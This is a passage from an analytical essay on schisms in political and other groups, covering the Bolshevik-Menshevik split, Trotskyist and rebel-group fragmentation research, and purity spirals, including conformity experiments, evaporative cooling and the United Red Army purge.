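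These two disputes removed seven votes, all of which had gone to Martov on the membership clause. Without those seven votes, Lenin's wording would have passed by 23 to 21. By Lenin's count, his supporters now had 24 votes and Martov's coalition had 20, instead of the 27 it would have had with the seven.

Martov had helped bring this about. He had spoken for naming the League in the rules, and he moved that the congress delete the Bund's clause. If he had cared only about winning the coming elections, he would have looked for wording that kept the Bund at the congress. He may not have foreseen the walkout, since the chairman remarked that the Bund's delegates had said more than once that their conditions were not an ultimatum. Still, he voted against delegates whose support he needed, on a question that he and Lenin both considered a matter of principle.

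The elections completed the split that the dispute over the rules had begun. Lenin writes that sixteen members of the Iskra organisation had already met privately to agree on a Central Committee. To win over the minority, the majority offered a list of five that included one of Martov's militants and one member of a southern newspaper group that the minority favoured. Eleven people supported the list and only Martov voted against it, but the rest abstained and they reached no agreement.

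Next, a supporter of Lenin proposed that the congress elect three editors of Iskra instead of confirming all six. Lenin claims that everyone expected the three to be Plekhanov, Martov and himself, which meant that Pavel Axelrod, Vera Zasulich and Alexander Potresov would lose their places. His reasons were practical, since the six had never met in full in three years and either he or Martov had put together every one of the 45 issues. The other side answered that the delegates knew the newspaper only as a whole and could not judge what each editor had contributed, and that electing three would tell the others they were superfluous. When a delegate alluded to friction on the board, Martov and three other editors left the hall so that people could speak freely, and the RSDLP minutes at this point describe an uproar in which nobody could hear anything. The delegates also disagreed about whose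 plan it had been. Trotsky said that only one editor had proposed it, while another delegate said Martov had told him that he and the other editors had approved it.

Trotsky asked for a secret ballot and lost by 19 votes to 17, with three abstentions, according to the RSDLP minutes. There is some doubt about how fair the voting was. A delegate called Makhov asked the secretaries to record that Lenin and Plekhanov had abstained in the first vote on confirming the old board, and had voted against it only in a second vote, after the proposal had carried. Plekhanov objected to publishing such details, but said that he and Lenin took full moral responsibility. The congress elected Plekhanov, Martov and Lenin to the board. Martov refused his seat, and his supporters would not hand in their ballots for the Central Committee.

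Lenin's followers became known as Bolsheviks, from the Russian for "majority", and Martov's as Mensheviks, from the word for "minority". Before the end of the year Plekhanov had changed sides and brought back the former editors of Iskra, and Lenin resigned from the newspaper. Lenin had denounced Martov's supporters for boycotting the bodies they had failed to win, but after losing Iskra he built a separate network of committees and, around the end of 1904, started his own newspaper. The two sides reunited in 1906 and split permanently in 1912. The 1906 congress adopted Lenin's wording of the membership clause, so the dispute over it can hardly have been what kept them apart.

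### How a lost vote leads to a split

In 1903 the party had no settled rule about what a defeated minority owed the majority. Lenin recounts that a member of the committee organising the congress publicly objected to one of the committee's decisions, and a colleague accused him of breaking discipline. Lenin, Plekhanov and Martov all defended him, arguing that no committee could bind a delegate at the congress. By 1906 both wings had accepted democratic centralism, the rule that members may debate a decision before the party takes it but must all carry it out afterwards. The Communist International later required its member parties to follow this rule, and Trotsky's followers kept it after the official Communist parties expelled them.

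The rule is reasonable in theory, since a strike committee won't win many strikes if the losers of a vote keep arguing on the picket line. But these groups mostly publish newspapers, hold meetings and explain the world, so "carrying out the decision" means telling other people something you think is false. A dissenting member of parliament can vote against his party, explain himself on television and wait for the leader to lose an election. A dissenter in a Leninist group must sell a newspaper that contradicts him, and because no election result is likely to discredit the leaders, he can only keep silent until the next conference or leave.

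Many such groups allow organised factions only in the few months before each conference, which in Hirschman's terms confines voice to that period. This rule may make splits more likely. A faction needs a platform, a list of sympathisers and some money, all of which a new organisation would also need. The months before a conference therefore help dissenters solve their hardest problem, finding one another. After the conference votes, the faction must dissolve, just when its members are best prepared to leave. If this is right, splits should come soon after conferences, as several of those described below did.

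Leaders may also discourage dissent in other ways. Scott Jay, a participant in the American far left, claims in *Sects and sectarianism* (2014) that members of Leninist groups hide their disagreements for fear that their friends will shun them. Leaders, he adds, hide their own differences from the members, since some have held full-time posts for years and would lose them if they lost the argument. Disagreements that surface late are harder to settle. Jay also thinks that recruitment entrenches divisions, because a group of a dozen must explain to every newcomer how it differs from the group it left, and these recruits may leave if it softens its position. His essay is a polemic and gives no counts, but *Politics of schism*, a study of the British Trotskyists before 1978, reached a compatible result. It argues that the group first drew a sharp boundary between itself and everybody else, and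 only then could its leaders impose a hierarchy on those inside. Lenin's membership clause was an attempt to draw such a boundary. The study rejects the view, which goes back to the sociologists Max Weber and Robert Michels, that egalitarian groups slowly accumulate rules until they become hierarchies.

### Trotskyists in America and Britain

The American Socialist Workers Party had about a thousand members when it split in April 1940. Trotsky, in exile in Mexico, taught that although a bureaucracy had seized power in the Soviet Union, it was still a workers' state because the state owned its industry. He concluded that socialists had to defend it in war even while they tried to overthrow Stalin. This position became hard to accept after Stalin's pact with Hitler and the Soviet invasions of Poland and Finland. A minority under Max Shachtman and James Burnham refused to defend the Soviet Union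 in such wars. They also accused the party's leader, James P. Cannon, of running it through a clique.

Burnham had already argued at the party's founding, two years earlier, that the Soviet Union was no longer a workers' state, and he stayed in the party after losing. By 1940 there was a war on, and the party had to take a position on it every week that members then had to repeat in public. Cannon's side won the convention and was willing to let the minority keep places on the leading committees and continue the argument internally, but not to let it publish its own public journal. The minority's leaders would not promise to carry out the convention's decisions, the majority suspended them, and roughly two fifths of the members left to form the Workers Party.

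In 1953 Cannon, who had enforced party discipline in 1940, refused to accept it from the Fourth International's leadership in Paris. The International considered itself a single world party, whose centre could give orders to national sections. Its secretary, Michel Pablo, expected a new world war and wanted Trotskyists to work inside the mass Communist parties, which he thought events would push to the left. When most of the French section refused, he suspended its leaders. Cannon feared the same treatment, since a minority in his own party sympathised with Pablo. He also feared, reasonably, that Pablo's policy would dissolve the movement. He expelled the minority and published an open letter against the International's leadership, and the American, British and dissident French groups formed a rival committee. Most of the two sides reunited in 1963, after reaching similar views of the Cuban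 revolution, but Pablo's leading British and French opponents stayed out.

British Trotskyists have split so often that it became a joke. Their one united party lasted from 1944 to 1949, and most of the larger groups afterwards descended from three of its members. Gerry Healy led what became the Workers Revolutionary Party. Ted Grant founded and led the Militant tendency inside the Labour Party. Tony Cliff, who held that the Soviet Union was a form of state capitalism and whose supporters Healy expelled in 1950, founded the group that became the British Socialist Workers Party. The Workers Revolutionary Party broke up in 1985, after members accused Healy of sexually abusing women in the party, and divided into several groups within a few years. Militant split in the early 1990s over whether to keep working inside Labour, and Grant ended up in the smaller part. By the 2010s Britain had well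 over a dozen Trotskyist organisations, most with no more than a few hundred members.

The 2013 crisis in the British Socialist Workers Party began with an allegation of rape, not a disagreement about doctrine. A young member alleged that a leading member had raped her. Instead of leaving the matter to the police or to outsiders, the party had its own disputes committee hear the complaint. Some of the committee's members knew the accused man well, and it decided that the complaint was not proven. Before the annual conference, the leadership expelled four members who had discussed the case in a private online conversation, accusing them of forming a secret faction. The conference narrowly approved the committee's report in January 2013, and under democratic centralism this should have ended the discussion.

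Many members would not treat the matter as closed. Opponents forced a special conference in March and lost, and some of them left to found the International Socialist Network. Others stayed as a faction until the regular conference in December, lost again, and formed a group called rs21. Hundreds of people left that year, many of them students.

The party's rules for political disputes made a bad situation worse. The leadership treated a question about justice and members' safety as a decision that members had to defend in unity, and it treated those who discussed it as factionalists. Some of its defenders also accused the critics of drifting from Marxism towards feminism, so a doctrinal difference appeared after the quarrel had begun. Jay thinks a leadership in this position can only expose what happened or defend itself at all costs. That seems too stark, because the party could have handed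 the case to somebody independent at the start, but by the first conference it probably had few other options.

### Does a strong centre hold armed groups together?

The American churches' disputes over slavery suggested that leaders who can silence dissent may keep a group together. Armed groups allow a wider test of this idea, because political scientists have classified many of them by how much control their leaders have.

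Joo and Mukherjee (2021), in *Rebel command and control, time, and rebel group splits*, followed rebel groups across the world from 1980 to 2014 and found that two fifths of them split. They counted 144 splits, and only those in which a top leader broke away and founded an organisation with its own name. Their simplest model uses 3,725 yearly observations. If all the splits fall within these, the rate is

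144 ÷ 3,725 ≈ 3.9% a year

This figure uses the same unit as the 0.7% figure for American denominations, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing denominations with whole civil wars. Rebel groups split about five times as often, and the true gap is wider because the count leaves out breakaways by lower-ranking commanders.

Rebel groups also lack the temporary immunity that Sutton and Chaves found in churches after a schism. A rebel group that had just split was more likely to split again. This fits the idea that immunity depends on a clean separation, since the two parts of a rebel group often go on to fight each other. Another possible explanation is that some groups are quarrelsome for reasons the data do not capture.

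Joo and Mukherjee graded each group's command from 1 (weakly centralised, with local commanders in charge of their own men) to 3 (a few leaders decide everything). In their fullest model, moving up one grade changes a score, from which the model calculates the probability of a split, by

−0.307 + 0.016 × age of the group in years

For a group in its fifth year, the effect of centralisation is about −0.23, so a stronger centre makes a split less likely. The effect reaches zero at around 19 years and is positive after that. Allowing for the margin of error, centralisation clearly lowers the risk of a split until about the tenth year and clearly raises it from about the twenty-eighth, but the data are inconclusive in between. When a highly centralised group ages from 15 years to 29, its yearly probability of splitting rises by about half, while a weakly centralised group's falls by 44%.

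Their explanation starts from the fact that most rebellions don't win. As the years pass, the senior leaders look for someone to blame, and in a centralised group everybody knows who made the decisions. The supreme leader responds by taking more power, which is easy because he already controls appointments, money and weapons. His colleagues would not believe a promise to share power again, so they leave with their followers. In the National Socialist Council of Nagaland, which fought for the independence of the Naga people from India, Thuingaleng Muivah and Isak Swu questioned the leadership of S. S. Khaplang in the 1980s. He excluded them from decisions and rewarded commanders who were loyal to him, and in 1988 they founded their own organisation under nearly the same name.

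Joo and Mukherjee could test that step only indirectly, because nobody has data on how much power rebel leaders hold from year to year. They found that older centralised groups were more likely to have leaders whom no internal election had chosen. A more serious doubt is whether weakly centralised groups are as united as they appear. Joo and Mukherjee describe the Casamance separatists in Senegal as cohesive for three decades, but other accounts say they were divided from the early 1990s between a northern front that accepted a ceasefire and a southern one that fought on. Commanders who already run their own forces can break away without founding a new organisation, so a count of new organisations will miss the split.

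In *Why Split?*, Asal, Brown and Dalton (2012) found that among 112 organisations representing ethnic groups in the Middle East, those with a factional or competing leadership were at greater risk of splitting, as were those that used violence. They contrast this with research on ordinary political parties, where factional leadership had seemed to help a party survive and grow. Their result also appears to conflict with Joo and Mukherjee's finding that centralised groups are vulnerable, which Joo and Mukherjee present as contradicting earlier claims by Asal and colleagues.

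The two results fit together better than this suggests, because they measure different things. Asal and colleagues asked whether a group's leaders were rivals. Joo and Mukherjee asked how much power leaders had over everyone below them, and deliberately left internal factions out of their measure. A group can be centralised and still have rival leaders, as the Naga council did before 1988. In Joo and Mukherjee's explanation, centralisation breaks up old groups by producing rivals. Asal and colleagues would then be describing a group's condition shortly before it splits, and Joo and Mukherjee one of the ways it gets there. The samples also differ, since the Middle Eastern organisations included some that did not use violence. The results still conflict on what a group should do. If factional leadership is dangerous at any age, the obvious advice is to concentrate power in one person, but Joo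 and Mukherjee's results suggest that this works for a decade or so and then makes a split more likely. I would trust the finding about factional leadership somewhat less as an explanation, because a group with competing leaders is already close to being split.

The pattern over time doesn't fit the Trotskyists neatly. The American party was two years old and firmly led when it split, so centralisation should have protected it. But Cannon controlled a newspaper and some meeting rooms, which gave him less hold over his members than a young rebel group has when it controls its members' weapons, pay and safety.

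### Sponsors, blocked careers and training

The leader's power over his rivals also depends on outsiders. Henning Tamm argued in 2016 that foreign states that support a rebel group affect its unity by changing the balance of power inside it. Money and weapons that pass through the leader help him deter challengers. If a sponsor supplies his rival instead, the rival gains the means to overthrow him or leave. Joo and Mukherjee found no significant effect of external support, but they recorded only whether a group had any. If Tamm is right, this result is expected, because support to leaders and support to rivals would cancel out.

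A government fighting a rebellion can sometimes play the same role. In March 2025 South Sudan's government put Riek Machar, the leader of the main opposition movement, under house arrest. The following month some of his colleagues in the capital named Stephen Par Kuol, one of the movement's ministers in the unity government, interim chairman, but others in the movement rejected the appointment. With Machar confined, his colleagues who still held ministries had advantages over those in the bush or abroad.

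Ambition among junior members can also divide a group. *Why Do Rebels Split?* (Stern, 2022) uses interviews and original data on leaders and factions to study Fatah, the Palestinian nationalist movement. Stern argues that when a group is centralised and its leaders are rarely replaced, younger activists who want influence have no peaceful way to gain it, so they form factions to force their way in. This helps to explain why a leadership that looks secure can face revolt from below. The argument may also fit the Trotskyists, since Cannon, Healy, Cliff and Grant each led an organisation for decades, and a talented thirty-year-old could reasonably conclude that he would never replace them. Factions do not always lead to splits, however, and many of the aggrieved members of Fatah stayed.

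Stern also examined 83 rebel groups active between 1989 and 2010 and found that those which had recently given their fighters military training were about 75% less likely to fragment. The proposed explanation is that training bonds fighters to one another, to their commanders and to the organisation, which makes leaving harder. But groups that can run training camps probably also have territory, money and competent commanders, and the effect of training is hard to separate from these advantages. Leaders who expect a revolt may also be too preoccupied to train recruits. In a further sample of 227 groups, those that recruited foreign fighters were more likely to fragment, even when the foreigners belonged to the same ethnic group as the local fighters. Shared experience apparently did more for cohesion than shared identity. Vanguard parties have no obvious equivalent to military training or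 foreign fighters, although strikes and demonstrations may create some of the same bonds as a training camp.

### Do leaders mean what they say?

Outsiders often assume that the doctrine in these quarrels is a cover for ambition. History Today's *The Bolshevik-Menshevik Split* describes Lenin as determined to gain complete control of the party's apparatus. Lenin partly supported this reading, at least about his opponents. In September 1903 he wrote that the two sides had parted only over who sat on the central bodies, and he blamed the rest on offended vanity. In 1904, however, he argued that Martov had proved to be an opportunist on a question of theory. Both statements served him when he made them, so neither is much evidence of what he believed.

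What people gave up is better evidence of their motives. Martov voted against the Bund although he needed its delegates, and he refused a seat he had won on the editorial board. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because he would have sat alone against Lenin and Plekhanov. In America, Burnham left the Workers Party within weeks of helping to found it and gave up Marxism altogether, which he would hardly have done if he had split a party in order to lead one. Shachtman's organisation never returned to Trotsky's view of the Soviet Union. If the doctrine had been a pretext, he could have dropped it once he had his own party, though by then it was also the party's reason to exist.

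The ambition theory also doesn't easily explain why followers leave. A leader who takes four hundred people out of a party of a thousand gains an organisation to lead, but most of the four hundred get only longer hours and higher dues, so they need some other reason to go. Personal loyalty must be part of the reason, since people follow friends and teachers out of a group as they followed them in. But many of those who left could explain their disagreements at length, and some had held their views for years.

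However, a doctrinal disagreement can last a long time without causing a split. Burnham's view of the Soviet Union was known in 1938. Lenin lost on the membership clause and, by his own account, accepted the defeat without complaint. In both cases the break came later, when the same people were also fighting over who would run the organisation and what the minority could say in public. Most likely, leaders generally mean what they say, and the struggle for control determines which of their many disagreements they can no longer tolerate. Lenin's "double knot" shows how sincere belief can produce that struggle. He wanted control over appointments because he thought his opponents were wrong, and he took their resistance as confirmation.

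These are all famous splits, so they cannot show how often doctrinal disputes end in a split when no leader stands to gain.

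## What is a purity spiral, and does it break groups apart?

In a purity spiral, the demands on members keep rising, so last year's devotion soon looks half-hearted. By contrast, the Russian Marxists argued in 1903 about how much to demand of a party member, but a congress settled on one wording in 1906.

The phrase "purity spiral" is fairly recent. The sociologists Bradley Campbell and Jason Manning applied it to campus activism in the United States in *The Rise of Victimhood Culture* (2018). According to a review published by SAFS, a Canadian society for academic freedom, they treat the spiral as a side effect that threatens its own movement. The journalist Gavin Haynes (2020) then brought the idea to a wider public in a BBC radio documentary and an accompanying essay.

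Haynes thinks a purity spiral begins when a community fixes on a single value that has no upper limit and no agreed interpretation. A church that asks for a tenth of its members' income has set a limit, so a member can meet its demand, but nobody can show that he is revolutionary enough. If a group has an agreed interpretation, or at least somebody entitled to give one, it can rule that a new demand is mistaken. Otherwise, the person making the stricter demand is hard to defeat, because any objection can count as a sign of weak commitment.

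People use "purity spiral" for several processes that can happen separately and have different outcomes. Members may compete to be the strictest, they may enforce rules they privately doubt, or moderates may leave.

### Competing in strictness

Haynes's main example is the knitting community on Instagram. The knitter Nathan Taylor started the hashtag Diversknitty to get people from different backgrounds to talk, and it drew more than 17,000 posts. Over the following months, the list of things that counted as racist grew. In January 2019, a knitter in Nashville wrote that her first trip to India would be like a flight to Mars, and after hundreds of angry comments she published a long apology. A wool dyer in Seattle then announced a break from Instagram because of what she called bullying, and people denounced her for stepping back. When Taylor wrote a poem asking everyone to calm down, critics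 called it an act of white supremacy. Later that year, one of the leading campaigners apologised for what she had failed to acknowledge in an interview.

Many of these knitters ran small businesses and sold to people who followed them personally, so an accusation could ruin their business and a reputation for moral leadership could help it. Because some of the reward for strictness was commercial, the case may not apply to groups whose members share only a cause. Haynes's account is also one-sided, because none of the more than 20 leading campaigners he approached would comment.

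Competition of this kind can end. Standing is relative, so once everybody meets a stricter demand, nobody has gained any, and they all have to live with the demand. How far people escalate probably depends on how much they must give up themselves. Few people will try to go further than a vow of poverty, but a denunciation on Instagram takes a minute to write. Spirals should last longest where strictness consists mostly of words, or of sacrifices that other people make.

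Rivals who both claim to be the purest can divide a movement. Haynes cites Mao's Red Guards, who set out in the late 1960s to destroy traditional Chinese culture and by 1968 were fighting one another over who represented the truest Maoism. He also quotes James Lindsay, who says that the atheist movement of the 2000s broke into two weaker communities after about half of it moved towards social justice. Lindsay has long opposed one of the two sides, so he is not a neutral source. The knitters had no organisation to split. After Taylor published a video giving his side in September, he received well over a thousand messages of support and earned back his lost income within two weeks. Presumably many of those people had disagreed with the campaign for months and said nothing.

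### Enforcing a rule you doubt

People who doubt a rule have an obvious reason to keep quiet, but it is less clear why they would help punish someone who breaks it. In 1978 Jim Jones, the leader of a sect in Guyana, asked more than 900 followers to drink poison. When Christine Miller, a member, argued against him in front of the congregation, others shouted her down. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) ask whether some of those who shouted were hiding doubts of their own. Nobody can know, but the general idea that people punish others to hide their own doubts can be tested.

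It comes from an earlier paper, *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005), which argues that true believers despise people who conform only to be accepted. A doubter who conforms therefore worries that others can see through him, and attacking a dissenter is an easy way to look sincere. The paper uses a computer model to test whether this worry could spread a rule that almost everybody dislikes.

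The model has 1,000 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are believers, who always obey the rule and who press others to obey it as long as at least two of their neighbours are breaking it. The rest privately oppose the rule, with an objection of strength S that varies evenly between 0 and 0.38. At each turn an opponent looks at his neighbours and calculates

pressure = (neighbours pressing for the rule − neighbours pressing against it) ÷ 8

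Each person obeys if the pressure is greater than S, and also presses others to obey if it is greater than S + 0.125, where 0.125 represents the extra effort. At the start, everyone does what they privately prefer and nobody presses anyone.

A believer with no other believers nearby puts a pressure of 0.125 on each neighbour. That is enough to make about a third of them obey, but none of them will enforce the rule, because enforcing takes a pressure greater than S + 0.125. Three adjacent believers put a pressure of 0.375 on a neighbour they share, which turns anybody whose S is below 0.25, about two thirds of the opponents, into an enforcer. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on his own neighbours, and the rule spreads. When Centola and colleagues scattered five believers among 995 opponents, the rule did not spread. When they put the believers together, nearly everybody ended up obeying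 and enforcing it. By then the believers could stop enforcing the rule, because the opponents were enforcing it on each other.

If everyone in the model can see everyone else, five believers are too few to spread the rule, and it spreads only when believers make up about a third of the population. Links between distant neighbourhoods also hold it back, and so can a larger number of believers. The rule still spreads when there are as many die-hard opponents as believers. If false enforcers can become sincere converts, the rule collapses, presumably because a sincere believer surrounded by obedient neighbours sees no need to enforce it.

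A commune or an underground cell somewhat resembles the grid, since its members see a lot of one another and little of anybody else. But nobody in the model can leave, so it cannot produce a split and instead produces a group that looks completely united. If opponents had somewhere else to go, some would probably leave instead of becoming enforcers. The model fits groups that are hard to leave better than it fits a political sect whose members can stop coming to meetings.

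Willer and colleagues ran experiments to test whether real people behave like the simulated ones. In one, 52 American undergraduates tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third held that wine with vinegar added. Each student sat at a computer and believed that five other students were also rating the wines, but the computer supplied their answers. Four of these fictitious tasters went before the student, praised the first cup and rated the second, identical one below even the one with vinegar. The fifth went after the student and rated the identical wines equally.

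Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 rated the second cup below the first, and three of these put it below the vinegar. All the students then graded one another's ability as tasters. The computer told half of them that the others would see these grades and told the rest that the grades were private. Students who had gone along with the group graded the lone dissenter below the conformists when the grades were public, but above them when the grades were private. Students who had not conformed favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

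In a second experiment, with 76 students, Willer and colleagues replaced the wine with a deliberately nonsensical text by the physicist Alan Sokal, which they presented as the work of a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it between a C minus and a D plus on average, while those who rated it after four others had praised it gave it about a B minus. Again, the students who had praised the text gave the lone critic a lower grade than the admirers only when their grades were public. In private they graded him about the same, which is weaker evidence of secret disagreement than in the wine experiment.

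Attacking a dissenter also seems to make a person look sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students read about a person who had praised the same nonsense in a group discussion, then guessed how he had rated it in an earlier confidential questionnaire. If he had given the text's critic a low mark for competence and a fellow admirer a high one, they guessed 7.73 out of 10. If he had given both the same middling mark, they guessed 6.31. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, say this claim implies that people will keep enforcing a rule as long as the group has insecure members with something to prove.

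The samples are small, and Willer and colleagues inferred private opinions from anonymous grades. Still, a computer randomly assigned students to the public or private condition, so being watched probably caused the difference between the two. In a pilot study with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar wine, and the students ignored them. People apparently need some doubt about their own judgement before they will enforce somebody else's. The students were also strangers who would never meet again, and grading required no sacrifice from them. Willer and colleagues suspect that the effect is stronger in religious and military groups that demand heavy sacrifices, but they did not test any.

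### When the moderates leave

A group can also become more extreme without any member changing their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compares this to a method physicists use to cool a gas. They hold the atoms in a trap that only the fastest can escape, and each escape lowers the average energy of those that remain. When a sect suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy, the sceptics are the most likely to leave. Those who remain are on average more devoted, and nobody is left to argue for moderation. The idea may predate Yudkowsky's essay, since a commenter on another forum post, *evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, credits the political theorist Russell Hardin with an earlier version.

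The usual explanation of why sects harden after a shock is that individual members change. People who have given up their jobs and property for a prophecy can't bear to admit the mistake, so they believe harder. This account owes much to *When Prophecy Fails*, Leon Festinger and two colleagues' 1956 study of a group that expected flying saucers. Yudkowsky, who argues that groups harden because doubters leave, points out that one member left as soon as the saucer failed to arrive. But Thomas Kelly argued in 2025, from archival papers, that the group broke up after the failure and did not grow more fervent, which makes it a doubtful example for either explanation.

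To see the effect of departures, suppose ten members have commitment levels from 1 to 10, and anyone more than 2 points below the average leaves.

| Round | Commitments present | Average | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 4 to 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 to 10 | 8 | nobody |

Member 4 was content at the start and leaves only because the others left. The average rises from 5.5 to 8, although no one becomes more committed. The process stops at five members because member 6 is exactly 2 points below the average. If members tolerate a gap of 3 points instead, members 1 and 2 leave, member 3 follows, and seven remain.

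The departures eventually stop because each one narrows the range of commitment among those who stay. If the least committed remaining member has commitment a, the group's average is (a + 10) ÷ 2, which is (10 − a) ÷ 2 above his own. If members tolerate a gap of t points between their own commitment and the average, he stays once 10 − a is at most 2t, which leaves 2t + 1 members when t is a whole number. The group shrinks to one person only if the tolerance is less than half a point.

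Departures will continue only if the remaining members become less tolerant or something widens the gap again. If the five survivors came to tolerate a gap of only 1 point, two more would leave. The gap could also widen if the most committed member raised his own standard. Suppose the member at 10 moves up to 11. The average becomes 8.2 and member 6 leaves. When the most committed member reaches 13, member 7 leaves. At 14 he loses member 8, which raises the average enough that member 9 leaves too, and he is alone. If all five had moved up together, nobody would have left. So the departure of moderates stops by itself, but it need not stop if the remaining members are also competing in strictness.

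The example assumes that only the less committed leave. If members also left when they were more than 2 points above the average, then 8, 9 and 10 would leave in the first round with 1, 2 and 3, and the average would stay at 5.5. In the churches, the stricter members have often been the ones to leave. The Presbyterians who left in 1936 thought their church had become lax, and so did most of the congregations that recently left the United Methodists. The United Methodists lifted their ban on gay clergy in 2024, after those congregations had left, so the departures made the parent body less strict. This fits Hirschman's point that those who care most may leave first. Whether the stricter or the less strict members leave probably depends on which side has just lost an argument.

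Yudkowsky's own evidence is anecdotal. When the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many sided with him and took up a looser version of her philosophy, and those who stayed with her were reportedly more fanatical than the group had been before. On a mailing list Yudkowsky belonged to, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them left or fell silent, and the discussion moved to the left. Only the first group split, though the same kind of sorting could explain both cases. He advises waiting well past the point where expelling someone seems justified, because once the outliers are gone, the group's position shifts and someone else becomes the outlier.

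Sutton and Chaves provide stronger support, although they were not testing this idea. They found a temporary calm after a schism, which the arithmetic above predicts once the range of commitment has narrowed.

### The United Red Army

Writers on purity spirals could most reasonably cite a Japanese revolutionary group of about thirty people that killed twelve of its own members in the mountains north-west of Tokyo in the winter of 1971–72. Patricia Steinhoff, a sociologist who has studied the group through much of her career, gave her explanation of the killings in *Dr. Patricia Steinhoff 3*, a 2007 interview published by Néojaponisme.

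The group began with a schism in the summer of 1969, when the Communist League, a student organisation, threw out the Red Army Faction, which had operated inside it for at least half a year. The faction announced that it was raising an underground army, and police arrested 53 members who were training with pipe bombs at a mountain inn. Its chief thinker was in custody by the following spring, and nine others hijacked an airliner to North Korea. According to *Terror in Japan*, a history published by Nippon.com, the remaining members merged in July 1971 with the Revolutionary Left, a small Maoist group. The faction had money from robberies, and the Revolutionary Left had guns from a raid on a shop.

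The two groups moved into a shared mountain base from late November, nine people from the Red Army and 19 from the Revolutionary Left. Mori Tsuneo, who led the Red Army, wanted control of the combined group. Nagata Hiroko, who led the Revolutionary Left, found fault with the only woman on Mori's side. Mori responded with a larger demand, that everybody become a true communist soldier with the will to win a war of annihilation. Members the leaders thought deficient had to criticise themselves until they overcame their weakness. The others beat them to help them do this, and left some tied up in bitter cold with little food. When people died, the group blamed the victims' lack of will and called it "death by defeatism", as e-flux's *All That is Certain Vanishes Into Air* explains.

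Haynes's two conditions fit this case closely. No amount of revolutionary will was enough, and the group had no text or vote that could settle what that will meant. Mori made up the doctrine as he went along, according to Steinhoff, and did not see what it was leading to until nearly a year later, when he killed himself in prison. The rivalry between the two leaders seems to have started the competition.

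Enforcement by doubters probably played a part too. Steinhoff says that Mori made members take part in the violence so that the others would not think them weak and make them the next victims. Students in the experiments, by contrast, chose to mark down the dissenter, and Willer and colleagues argue that enforcement looks sincere largely because nobody has ordered it. In the mountains the leaders did order it, so a member who struck a comrade may have been showing obedience and fear more than belief. We can't tell how many members privately doubted what they were doing.

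Moderates did not simply drift away during the purge. Members knew they might be killed for leaving, because the Revolutionary Left had already killed two members who fled an earlier base in August 1971. Four people escaped during the purge, but others came back after the leaders sent them out on errands. Moderates and radicals had separated earlier, when many students were abandoning politics and the police were arresting the older leaders. Steinhoff thinks the younger recruits who replaced such leaders in underground groups were more radical and had less perspective because they had never known the movement in its milder days.

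Steinhoff also blames the pressure of the police search and how hard it was, in a Japanese group of that time, to tell a leader to stop. Her chapter "Death by Defeatism and Other Fables", in Lebra's *Japanese Social Organization* (1992), argues that Japanese customs of authority and loyalty aggravated a conflict that could arise in groups anywhere. In a comment on the Néojaponisme interview, a reader who had studied Swedish radicals wrote that a Maoist group in Sweden, the Rebels, had nearly killed people in similar sessions. This is only a website comment, but it supports her view that such conflicts can arise outside Japan.

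The purge did not cause a schism, and the four people who escaped did not found a rival group. Of the 29 people who had been at the base, not counting a baby, 13 remained after the deaths and escapes. Police arrested eight of them while they were on the run. The last five seized a lodge and a hostage and held out together against a siege until 28 February 1972. Another Red Army member, Shigenobu Fusako, had clashed with Mori and gone to the Middle East, where she founded what became the Japanese Red Army, a rival of a sort that did not come out of the purge.

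### Is the idea any good?

Many people distrust the term because they mostly meet it in attacks on left-wing activists. A review in UnHerd says Campbell and Manning expected critics to place them in the opposing camp because of their vocabulary, and adds that they support equality and diversity and worry about the far right. *A new book and a video on victimhood culture* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018) defends their book as sociology, not polemic, because it covers cases on both the left and the right. Haynes says much the same of his own essay and mentions neo-Nazis who split into ever more "Aryan" sub-groups.

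None of this quite answers the complaint, because the label also implies that strict people are showing off, and sometimes they are right. The abolitionists who would not share a church with slaveholders must have looked like purists to the Methodist bishops. It is better to describe the processes without judging the demand, since a rising standard can be a good one whether or not people raise it to gain status. One way to find out if status is a motive is to compare people's public and private judgements, as Willer and colleagues did, and a researcher could do this for any cause.

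Another complaint, which is correct, is that nobody has measured how often purity spirals occur. Researchers have counted schisms per group per year among denominations but have no such count for spirals, so nobody can say what share of schisms they cause. Defenders can reply that spirals are measurable. Groups leave rule books, membership forms and records of expulsions, which could show when the requirements rose, who proposed the change and who left. So far, the experiments show that people will enforce a judgement they doubt, but not that doing so wrecks organisations.

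Writers on the subject also tend to choose disasters such as Salem, the Red Guards or Robespierre, and rarely discuss groups that became slightly stricter and then relaxed. Philip Eate (2008), in *The Replication and Excess of Disciplinary Power in Sekigun and Aum Shinrikyo*, compares the Red Army with the sect Aum Shinrikyo, but both groups adopted deadly forms of discipline, so the comparison cannot show how many similar groups did not. A detailed case can still show how a process works, even if it can't show how common the process is. The comparisons that do exist suggest that a deadly ending is not inevitable. Steinhoff says that American radicals went underground in much the same way as the Japanese, but nothing like the purge followed. She thinks the difference lay partly in the police, who in Japan were closing in on the group as it turned inward, and partly in the Americans' greater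 readiness to leave.

The most damaging criticism is that a spiral may leave a smaller, united group. The numerical example ends with five members, all within 2 points of their average, and the computer model ends with nearly complete conformity. Even the United Red Army's survivors stayed together. Strictness seems to hold some religious communities together, so a rising standard might sometimes strengthen a group while shrinking it.

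That criticism is right that these processes by themselves only drive members out of a group, while a schism also requires those who leave to act together. A spiral makes joint action more likely when it shocks many members at once, as the news about Rand and Branden did, and less likely when it drives them out one by one. The Red Guards suggest that a schism can also happen when the purists themselves divide, because each side claims the stricter reading and no one whom both sides would obey is willing to choose between them.

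## Why do some strict communities last for generations?

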